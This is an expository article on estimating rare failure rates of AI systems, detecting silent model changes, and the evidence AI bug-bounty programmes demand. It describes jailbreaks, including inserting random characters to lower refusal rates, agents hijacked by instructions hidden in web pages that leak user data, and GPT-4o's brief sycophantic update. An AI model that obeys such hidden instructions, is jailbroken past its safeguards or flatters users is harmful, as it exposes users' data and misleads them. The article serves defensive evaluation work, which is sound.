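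Suppose in a sample of 1,000 requests, the 1% most likely to fail each have a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have a probability of at least 1%. The negative natural logarithms of these two probabilities are 6.91 and 4.61, so narrowing the group tenfold reduced the logarithm by a third. The method assumes this pattern continues, so the worst of 10,000 requests should have a logarithm of about 3.07, which is a failure probability of 4.6%. The worst of 100,000 should have a logarithm of about 2.05, which is a probability of 13%.

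Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample instead of two points. They convert each request's probability *p* to a score *ψ* = −log(−log *p*) and fit a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, where 1/*n* is the share of requests with a score above *ψ*. Extreme value theory predicts such a line for the upper end of many distributions, but not all.

The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The tests used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing time, most of them measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50 because some forecasts were very far off.

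A smaller test was closer to what a reporter would do. The researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. Their forecasts of the worst probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Their forecasts of whether any request would fail more than half the time were right 75% of the time. This test needs no access to the model's weights, but it takes at least a million answers, which is more than most reporters can afford.

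The forecasts are reliable only if future requests are similar to those in the sample. If attackers learn which wordings work and share them, the worst request can arrive much earlier than forecast. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a different sample could give a noticeably different line. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets of requests up to about 1,000 times larger than the sample, but a popular service receives billions of requests.

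A reporter who has made 3,000 attempts without a failure and can't use either method should use the rule of three and report a failure rate below about one in 1,000 for the wordings tested. A service that receives a million such questions a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day.

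## Finding out whether the hosted model has changed

Suppose the shop's customer repeats her test a month later and gets 2 failures in 200 attempts instead of 14. She can't rely on the provider's announcements to find out whether the system has changed, because providers sometimes announce changes late or not at all.

### Documented changes

The name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 contains a date, so many programmers assumed that the model behind it would not change. In May 2025 Google redirected the name to a newer version, 05-06. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one programmer described spending hours looking for a mistake in their own code. They had requested 03-25, but the version string in the response was 05-06.

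Google's announcement said that the old name now pointed to the newer version, according to a reader who quoted it in an online discussion started by arnaudsm. People who missed that sentence could not tell from the name that the model had changed. The old version was still available through Google's Vertex service, according to a reply in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, so two people using the same dated name could reach different models. A reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirms that Google later redirected 05-06 as well.

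In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, unusually eager to agree with its users. Ristea and Mavroudis recount in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI blamed training that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew the update within four days. The model was still called GPT-4o after both the update and its withdrawal.

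Between August and early September 2025, Claude's answers got worse because of three infrastructure bugs, not a planned update. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes running Claude on three hardware platforms as a challenge.

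According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company had found the causes and deployed mitigations by 12 September, and it published a technical account on 17 September. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. That statement is about deliberate reductions, and a customer whose requests reached a faulty server still got worse answers. Another customer might have been unable to reproduce them at the same moment.

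A model's hidden instructions, called the system prompt, can change too. In three incidents in 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

In January 2026, Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It recorded the switch in its public changelog, but a program that used the old name would have kept working without an error.

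Papers also cite an older comparison of two openly different versions of GPT-4 as evidence of silent change. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported in 2023 that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the versions were openly different, but *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes the drop as happening without any version change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a change in ability. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly, and the study didn't check whether the code inside was correct.

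### Comparing two sets of answers

Someone who saved a model's answers last month can compare them with today's. Two samples from an unchanged model will also differ, so the comparison has to allow for chance. Statisticians call such a comparison a two-sample test. Its false-alarm rate is the chance that it indicates a change when there is none, and its power is the chance that it detects a real one.

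Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for language models:

1. Send 25 prompts to the reference system, ten times each, and do the same with the system under test. The reference can be the same service at an earlier date.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both contain the same token.
3. Add the average count for pairs within the reference sample to the average for pairs within the new sample, then subtract twice the average for pairs that have one answer from each.
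4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the result. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.

Suppose two old answers match at 40 positions on average, two new answers also match at 40, and an old and a new answer match at 30. The distance is 40 + 40 − 2 × 30 = 20. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero.

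Gao and colleagues asked five open-weight models to continue snippets of Wikipedia text, with up to 50 tokens per answer. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power to detect compressed weights and watermarked text was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing a 16-bit model from a 32-bit one. In another experiment, they trained a model further on computer code, and the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts were unrelated to code.

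In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where companies offer a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would produce one or two such results. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Counting matches by position is quick but crude. If the new model begins every answer with one extra word, every later word shifts by one place and hardly any still match, even though the content is the same.

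### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return log-probabilities, which contain much more information than the chosen words. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use them to test for changes between two occasions. On each occasion they send the single letter "x" ten times, ask for one token in reply, and average the log-probability of each possible token. The test statistic is the absolute change in these averages, averaged over tokens. If two tokens' averages move from −0.50 to −0.80 and from −1.20 to −1.10, the statistic is (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. Shuffling the results between the two occasions then shows whether ordinary variation could explain a change of that size.

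This works because training usually alters all of a model's weights, so even a prompt unrelated to the training tends to get slightly different probabilities. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, some with changes as small as one training step. They measured detection with the AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, against 0.878 for a test based on algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with log-probability tracking would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra test and $146 for Model Equality Testing.

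The team also checked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year at each endpoint, so they flagged a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models.

Nobody has confirmed these changes. When the team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

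Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities, and OpenAI's reasoning models no longer return them. The cheapest test needs log-probabilities, so it doesn't work on some of the models people are most likely to report flaws in.

### Inputs on the border

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from the text alone. They look for a border input, a prompt for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the scores of the two tokens differ by *d* at temperature *T*, the likelier one has a probability of

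1 / (1 + exp(−*d* / *T*))

Suppose two tokens start with equal scores and a small update moves the scores apart by 0.01. At temperature 1, the likelier token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of attempts to detect. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a service that used to return each token about half the time now returns the same one almost every time.

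The B3IT method finds border inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those whose answers don't all start with the same token. On most services, this search took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. A later check collects three answers to each of the five, for a total of 15 requests.

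Three answers to one prompt would not be enough to show that the model has changed. Even if the two possible answers are still equally likely, all three will be the same a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is only about 0.1%, if the answers are independent.

On altered open-weight models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best text-only rival reached 0.88 and cost $67. The team also checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. At least one of these was confirmed, Together AI's replacement of the Mistral model.

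B3IT needs a very low temperature and must see the first token the model produces, so it has trouble with some recent models whose service fixes the temperature at 1 or hides the model's reasoning. The team found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for reasoning tokens. A border input may also stop being one after an update, so the tester may need to find new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids this search by using the same ordinary prompts for every model. It accumulates evidence in a way that lets the tester check the results repeatedly and stop at any time.

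### Comparing a relay with the official service

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test of whether a relay service, such as OpenRouter, provides the model it advertises. The test uses five simple prompts that ask the model to choose from a set of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models tend to favour different options, and one may pick a certain number far more often than another does.

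The tester collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the official service, then 50 answers to each from the relay. A chi-squared test, which compares counts in categories, gives a p-value for each prompt. The method combines the five p-values so that one strong result can outweigh several weak ones. For example, if one prompt gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005.

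Miao and colleagues tried all 240 pairings of 16 models, with one as the advertised model and another as its replacement. They reported the test's overall accuracy for four of the advertised models, and it was above 99.5% for each with 250 requests. A check cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The 5,000 reference answers cost up to $0.96, but the tester can reuse them.

The test's accuracy depends on keeping the settings identical. Small changes, such as adding a neutral instruction, caused the test to misidentify an unchanged Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a different system in up to 31% of audits. Instructions to answer in lower case or in a particular format caused the same error in at least 99% of audits of DeepSeek Flash. A relay that adds one harmless sentence to every request could therefore look as if it had switched models.

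| Test | What the tester must see or control | Requests per check | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Full answers | 250, plus 250 for the reference | Median power of 77.4% at 5% false alarms |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10, plus 10 for the reference | AUC of 0.915 |
| B3IT | First token, at a very low temperature | 15, plus 250 for the reference and a search for prompts | AUC of 0.9 |
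| Relay audit | Short answers, with settings held fixed | 250, plus 5,000 for the reference | Over 99.5% correct for four advertised models |

The results in the last column aren't directly comparable. B3IT and log-probability tracking had to detect slight edits to a model, while the relay audit had to distinguish entirely different models, which is much easier.

All four tests need a reference sample. A reporter who starts monitoring after a suspected change can't recover the earlier answers, so it makes sense to collect it on the same day as the failures. For some tests, 250 short answers are enough and would cost very little through an API, but the shop's customer would have to type every request into a chat window.

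### The failure rate at two dates

Someone interested in one flaw can skip the general tests and compare its failure rate at two dates. The customer had 14 failures in 200 attempts last month and has 2 in 200 now. If nothing had changed, the date would make no difference, and each of the 16 failures would be equally likely to fall in either month. The chance that exactly *k* of them fall in the second month is

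C(200, *k*) × C(200, 16 − *k*) / C(400, 16)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding the results for *k* = 0, 1 and 2 gives 0.00175. A split of 2 and 14 would have been just as surprising the other way round, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or 0.0035. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and free statistical software includes it. If the failure rate were the same in both months, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 285 comparisons.

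Comparing the developer's ten attempts without a failure with the customer's 14 failures in 200 gives a p-value of 1, so the comparison provides no evidence that the model changed. Even with 200 attempts on each date, a fall from 14 failures to 5 gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The customer should use the same ten wordings equally often on both dates. If one wording caused all 16 failures, she can compare 14 failures in 20 with 2 in 20, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002. This is stronger evidence of a change, but only for that wording.

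The p-value also assumes that the failure rate is steady within each month. Suppose it varies from day to day with a standard deviation of three points, as in the earlier example. If the customer ran each test on a single day, the six-point fall would be only about 1.3 standard errors, and ordinary daily variation could explain it.

A low p-value doesn't identify the cause, which could lie with the shop, the provider or the order database. The failure also still occurs, and two failures in 200 attempts give a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.6% for its rate.

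### Missed changes and irrelevant ones

A general test can miss a change that greatly affects one flaw. If a provider adds a filter that blocks only questions about breaking into computers, the answers to "x" and to requests for a random number will stay the same, but a dangerous answer that someone reported last week may now be impossible to get. A test that reads only the first token also can't detect a change that affects only later parts of an answer.

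A test's measure matters as much as its prompts. *RADE* (2026) proposes tracking the share of requests for which two versions of a system produce different types of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. It warns that this misses a change in content when the type stays the same. If the shop's assistant answers the parcel question both before and after an update, the measure records no change, even if the second answer contains someone else's order. *RADE* therefore recommends checking correctness separately for each task.

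A detected change may not have affected the flaw. Log-probability tracking can detect a single training step, which may be too small to have a measurable effect on a failure that occurs in 7% of attempts. In one of its detections, the words had changed but their probabilities had not, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in the program that divides text into tokens. *RADE* also points out that a changed outcome may be an improvement rather than a failure.

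OpenAI's older interface returns a value called system_fingerprint with each response, which identifies the configuration that served the request. This value is less useful for spotting changes than it seems, because it varies widely even when the model name, prompt and settings stay the same. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values for six OpenAI model names, using the same prompt and settings every time. The steadiest dated snapshot returned 37 different values, the most common of which accounted for only 18.8% of its responses, and another snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, returned 129 different values.

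Those values show that the serving configuration varied, but not that the answers did. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025 and detected no change in its token probabilities. The two studies covered different months, so they don't settle whether the answers change when the fingerprint does, but a developer shouldn't dismiss a report just because the fingerprint is different. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer Responses interface doesn't return it.

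Cheap general monitoring can detect that a model has changed, while repeating the tests of a flaw helps show whether that flaw is still there. An alert is a good reason to rerun the reported prompts, but the reporter should still rerun them occasionally without one.

### Dishonest substitution

Unlike the providers discussed so far, a reseller that charges for an expensive model and secretly uses a cheaper one has a reason to fool the tests.

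*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. The researchers found 17 such services, which had been used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services against a collection of model fingerprints. Eleven failed, and three more differed substantially from the official models.

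On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through Google's official service but about 37% through the three shadow services. Depending on the endpoint, answers were scored as either less harmful than the official model's or nearly twice as harmful. Someone who found a dangerous answer through one of these services could therefore send Google or OpenAI a report about another company's model.

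According to Zhang and colleagues, a fingerprint match between an endpoint's answers and those of a particular cheaper model supports the claim that the service switched to that model, but doesn't prove it. A drop in accuracy alone is weaker evidence because faulty software could also cause it. An endpoint that passes the test may switch models the next day.

A dishonest service can also send only some requests to a different model. In Model Equality Testing, the distance between two systems is proportional to the square of the share of altered answers. If a service uses another model for one request in five, the distance is only one twenty-fifth of what it would be if it always used that model. Miao and colleagues estimated the share by finding the mixture of two known models that best fit the answers. When half the requests went to a substitute, their estimate was typically off by about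 six percentage points with 50 answers to each prompt. But this was a simulation in which every request was equally likely to go to the substitute.

A provider that cheats more carefully would recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Private prompts that resemble ordinary requests make this harder, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software-only test reliably detects substitution by a determined provider. Private prompts also don't help with misconduct that leaves no trace in the answers, such as charging for more tokens than the model used, which *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes as undetectable from outside.

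Contracts can also be an obstacle. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that six of nine major model providers had terms restricting benchmarking or competitive uses in ways that could discourage outside tests.

### Signed identity and secure hardware

A provider can give stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that its owner can't secretly alter while it is running. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how this could identify the system behind an answer:

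1. The protected environment loads the model's weights and software, and the hardware computes a hash of them.
2. The hardware signs a report that links this hash to a signing key held inside the environment.
3. The environment signs each answer with that key.
4. The user checks the signatures and compares the hash with the one from an earlier answer.

If the two hashes are the same, both answers came from the same weights and software. A reporter could include the signed answer in a report, and the developer could then show whether it had tested the same system. Unlike a statistical test, comparing hashes is no less reliable when the provider knows which prompts to expect.

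However, the hash covers only what the provider loads into the protected environment. A router that chooses between models, a filter applied to the answer or the shop's order database could change without changing the hash. The user also has to trust the hardware and the initial setup. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the scheme fails if the provider controls the whole attestation process, and that commercial services would need a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI.

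A hash is also meaningless until someone matches it to a known model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* says this requires open-source serving software and a way to distribute the correct hashes. Even then, a different hash shows only that something has changed. Either a minor speed improvement or a new set of weights would alter it, so the developer would still have to rerun the reported prompts.

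Instead of relying on the special hardware, a provider can use a cryptographic proof to show, without revealing the model's weights, that it ran a calculation with a particular model. This has been too slow for ordinary use. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite zkLLM, which takes several minutes to produce one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. *IMMACULATE* also uses proofs and aims to keep the overhead low for honest providers.

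Replicate, a company that hosts models, already identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available, so a user can request the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest form of version control among the 16 companies they examined. It is simpler than using secure hardware, but users have to trust Replicate to run the version they requested.

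### What providers promise

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers and seven hosting companies on what they disclose about updates. The nine providers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One researcher did the scoring and the other checked the evidence.

| Practice | Providers out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
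| Publishes release notes | 8 |
| Documents how to use a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes a central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| Marks safety-related changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model they reach is the one in its safety tests | 0 |

Release notes covered new models and prices better than changes to existing models. None of the seven providers that also had a chatbot said which dated snapshot the chatbot used, so a person who finds a flaw in one of these chatbots can't look up the matching API version.

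A provider can point an alias to a new model many times. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat pointed to a succession of models over 19 months, through ten documented releases. Even when a provider promises to keep a snapshot fixed, as Anthropic does, the promise doesn't cover the router or the safety classifiers.

Notice periods for preview models are short. Google promises at least two weeks' notice before it deprecates a preview model, according to documentation quoted in a reply to Pulkit_Agarwal in *Vertex AI generative models return 404 NOT_FOUND*. It may not have kept to that in 2026. According to ModelsLab, a vendor of AI services, Google announced on 26 February that it would shut down gemini-3-pro-preview on 9 March, 11 days later. ModelsLab also says the "latest" alias switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro three days before the shutdown. A developer that took two weeks to look at a flaw report could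 have found the model no longer available on the public service.

A model that its developer has retired sometimes remains available on another host. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. During those 143 days, an outsider could still have tried to reproduce an old report through Bedrock. But if the failure doesn't appear on another host, the cause may be the host rather than the model. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and that filter might stop the failure.

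## What reporting programmes accept as proof

A reporter who has saved every attempt and measured a failure rate still has to persuade the developer. Companies that pay for reports publish rules about the evidence they want, mostly taken from software security, where a good proof of concept normally works every time. In August 2024, a competition in Las Vegas tried out evidence rules for a model that fails only some of the time.

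### The DEF CON flaw bounty

Generative Red Team 2 was a competition at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. Over two days, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prizes. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel from the institute and its partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports.

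The competition adopted Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw, so participants had to show that OLMo's behaviour contradicted its model card, the document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims that no model could meet. One was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, according to a participant who wrote about the event for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Anyone could test this claim by counting refusals.

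The judges published a rubric with three criteria:

- Significance: is the problem important?
- Evidence: do the data support the report?
- Consistency: does the behaviour violate the documentation?

Whether a failure violates a model card depends on what the card promises, rather than on how reliably the failure repeats. A model that failed on 12% of attempts could violate a card that promised a failure rate of at most 5%, but a model that failed every time on a task its card excluded would not violate that card.

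Each report needed something like a small peer review, so the judges made quick checks first and read closely only the reports that passed. They sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw didn't seem significant. Most often, the participant had shown a known type of failure once, without evidence that it was systematic. Many of these reports contained a single jailbreak, a prompt that disguises a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. McGregor and colleagues accept that one such prompt may point to a wider problem, but it may also be an unlucky sample.

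This frustrated people who were used to software bugs, so during the first day the judges began offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. Participants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks and earn $50 for each. By the end of the day the judges had stopped paying for single jailbreaks, though other single prompts could still earn $50.

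### Two participants' accounts

Dustin Farley, who had never attended DEF CON before, describes his weekend there in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*. He won two $500 awards, seven $50 awards and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. The total of $2,350 was almost a third of all the money paid out, and it matches the winnings of a participant whom McGregor and colleagues call "the security engineer".

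The judges responded to one of a participant's early reports by asking him to quote the part of the model card it contradicted and compare the failure rate in the card with the one he had observed. He didn't know what a model card was, so he went to their table to ask. That night he ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at 3 a.m., but the judges wanted more data. The next day he learned to send prompts with a program instead of through the website, and he concluded that a solid case needed at least 100 different prompts.

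The judges had good reason to ask for more prompts, even after five hundred attempts. Farley's report led them to add a warning to the model card that inserting random characters into malicious requests could lower the refusal rate from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%. Suppose the true rate was 69% and, as an extreme case, OLMo either always or never refuses a given prompt. Twenty prompts would then give a 95% interval of about 49% to 89%, which barely excludes the card's 90%. A hundred prompts would give 60% to 78%, even if he tried each one only once.

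The CSET participant won the prize for the best single report. OLMo's model card claimed that the model could handle all common uses and didn't mention legal advice, so the participant asked it for help with nonexistent laws. OLMo summarised an invented Nevada bill on "AI sanitation". The participant submitted eight such prompts with statistics on each. The judges replied that the report was close to earning the larger award but needed 20 different prompts, so the participant wrote 12 more.

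The judges responded by changing the model card to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues mention that other documentation, which the participants hadn't seen, already ruled it out. Whether the behaviour counted as a flaw therefore depended on which document a person had read. The judges' edit didn't change the model, so a user who hadn't read the new card could still have asked about an imaginary law and received a confident summary.

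The CSET account raises a difficulty with using a published rate as the standard. If the card promises that the model refuses 95% of toxic questions, and a reporter finds that it refuses only 90% of those about left-handed people, it is unclear whether the developer should change the card. A reporter who tests enough groups will probably find one like this by chance, even if the true refusal rate is 95% for every group. With 100 questions per group, any one group has a 2.8% chance of showing a rate of 90% or lower, but the chance that at least one of 20 groups does is 44%. A developer should therefore ask how many groups the reporter tested, and repeat the test on the group in question with new prompts.

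### Complete logs and a misconfigured filter

The competition's software recorded every prompt and every answer, so participants couldn't hide the attempts that produced no failure and present the failures as typical. In spot checks, the judges found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data. McGregor and colleagues would exclude people who submit such reports from a commercial programme. They also suggest a reputation system that filters submissions by each person's record, like the one run by Bugcrowd, the company that handled the competition's reports.

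Complete logs didn't show which answers were failures. Participants couldn't label each answer as safe or unsafe in the software, so they had to describe their judgements in the text of the report. McGregor and colleagues call a labelling tool the most powerful improvement that organisers could make, and found that the automatic scores caused more confusion than they removed. Farley lost a possible award because he had left the statistics out of his last report and had no time to count the results by hand.

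The judges also found that the system under test wasn't set up as they had expected. A separate model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests and answers. When WildGuard detected one, the software should have inserted a fixed refusal. Instead, the software sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo didn't always follow. This made jailbreaks easier, and many of the reports directly or indirectly reflected this setup.

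Those reports were still accurate about the system the participants had used. They were weaker evidence about OLMo and WildGuard in general, because someone who connected the two models with a fixed refusal would probably have measured a lower failure rate. The participants couldn't have known this, since the organisers hadn't shown them how the parts fitted together. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should describe how the whole system performs, not only the model.

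Few companies could copy the whole process, because the judges sat in the same room as the participants, could explain what a report lacked, and could consult lawyers and other specialists. Even so, the judges had trouble with answers in Japanese and Korean and required English from the second day. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer without the expertise to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

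### What companies ask for now

Of the companies compared here, only OpenAI publishes a minimum reproduction rate. Its Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March 2026, covers problems that could cause harm but are not ordinary security holes (OpenAI, 2026). One category covers agents, models that can act for a user, for example by browsing the web or sending email. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them and leak the user's data. OpenAI accepts a report of such hijacking only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time.

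The percentage applies only to that category. For other harmful actions by an agent, OpenAI asks for evidence of plausible and material harm. The programme also generally requires an issue to be "consistently reproducible", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, and to be one that a clear set of steps could fix. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for those that involve particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

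OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how many attempts a reporter should make. The number matters when an attack's success rate is close to the required 50%. If each test consists of ten attempts, an attack that works half the time would succeed fewer than five times in 38% of tests, while one that works 40% of the time would succeed at least five times in 37% of tests. With 100 attempts per test, the weaker attack would reach 50 successes in only about 3% of tests.

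Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* doesn't set a percentage of attempts that must succeed, but it requires that a vulnerability be reproducible on the latest version of the chatbot. Users can't choose which version they get, so in practice the failure must still occur when Microsoft's staff look for it, and it may have vanished by then. Microsoft also asks for the conversation ID, which a user can get by typing "/id" in the chat.

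Microsoft pays ten times as much for a complete report as for an incomplete one (for example, $30,000 rather than $3,000 for the most serious type of code injection). This gives reporters a strong reason to record the details, while still paying something for a real but poorly documented finding. Microsoft's rules also exclude cases in which the model only simulates running code. A chatbot can print convincing output for a program that never ran, so a transcript doesn't prove that an attacker could run code.

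For a separate event in February and March 2026, Microsoft asked researchers to explain how they expected the system to behave. This is close to the consistency criterion at DEF CON, except that researchers describe the standard themselves instead of quoting it from a model card.

Anthropic's public bounty policy, dated May 2026, covers the company's infrastructure and code. Anthropic requires steps that reproduce the problem and a working proof of concept, and may close AI-written reports that turn out to be false or only theoretical. If two people report the same problem, the first gets the reward only if Anthropic can fully reproduce it from that person's report. The programme excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, which Anthropic asks people to report by email with enough detail to replicate them. The policy sets no minimum for how often they must occur.

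Anthropic has also paid for jailbreaks in programmes open only to invited researchers. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an offer of up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that consistently defeated the safeguards across many topics. Anthropic gave no percentage there either. The condition is closer to the DEF CON judges' demand for many prompts than to OpenAI's 50%, because it concerns how widely a method works as well as how often.

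Google started a bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes rewards for attacks that change a victim's account or leak data, and mentions no minimum success rate. The programme excludes jailbreaks and other content problems, which Google asks people to report through the product itself, with the model's name and the context. Exceptional reports can earn up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

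| Programme | Evidence | Stated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2024, $500 award | At least 20 different prompts, with counts | Worse than the model card's figure, where it had one |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | A consistently reproducible problem with a clear remedy | At least 50%, for agents hijacked by third-party text |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Reproduction on the latest version, with a conversation ID requested | None |
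| Anthropic, public bounty | Reproducible steps and a working proof of concept | None |
| Anthropic, invited researchers, 2025 | A jailbreak that works across many topics | "Consistently", with no percentage |

The shop's customer would have trouble finding a programme that would accept her report. No attacker was involved, so OpenAI's category for hijacked agents wouldn't cover the fault. The fault might also be in the shop's order tool rather than the model, in which case the model's developer would have nothing to fix.

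### When repetition does harm

Some rules make it difficult to measure a failure rate. Anthropic tells researchers not to exploit a vulnerability beyond what is needed to reasonably prove it exists, and not to use tools that generate a lot of traffic. One successful attempt may be enough proof in ordinary software, but measuring a failure rate takes repeated attempts. Each of the customer's 14 failures showed her another person's order, and a larger test would have exposed more orders.

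OpenAI's programme partly addresses this problem by requiring researchers to use only test accounts they own as victims. A researcher can then hijack an agent 100 times and leak only invented data. The customer can't do this alone, because she doesn't control whose order the assistant will reveal. She would do better to report the first few failures straight away and ask the shop to create dummy customers before anyone makes hundreds of attempts.

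### A report form that includes the rate

A standard form could ask every reporter for a failure rate without setting a minimum. Longpre and Appel describe such a form in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, an article on a Stanford University website. They developed the form with researchers in machine learning, security, law and policy.

The form, called an AI Flaw Report, asks for:

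- the system involved and the relevant times,
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it,
- the policies that the flaw violates, and
- tags that help the developer decide what to deal with first.

If the flaw concerns a model's answers, Longpre and Appel recommend adding statistics on how often the undesirable answers appear "for relevant prompts".

The failure rate can vary greatly depending on which prompts are counted as relevant. If one wording caused all 14 failures, the customer could truthfully report 70% for that wording or 7% across her ten wordings. The shop might calculate 0.1% across all the messages its assistant receives, most of which have nothing to do with parcels. A developer can compare the percentages in two reports only if each report describes the prompts used and how the reporter chose them.

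Longpre and Appel also propose a coordination centre that would pass reports to every company affected, because a flaw in one model often exists in similar ones. The description of the flaw would be useful to all the companies, but the rate would apply only to the system the reporter tested. A company that received a report of a 7% rate on another company's model would need to make its own attempts to find the rate on its own.

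### The case for a minimum rate

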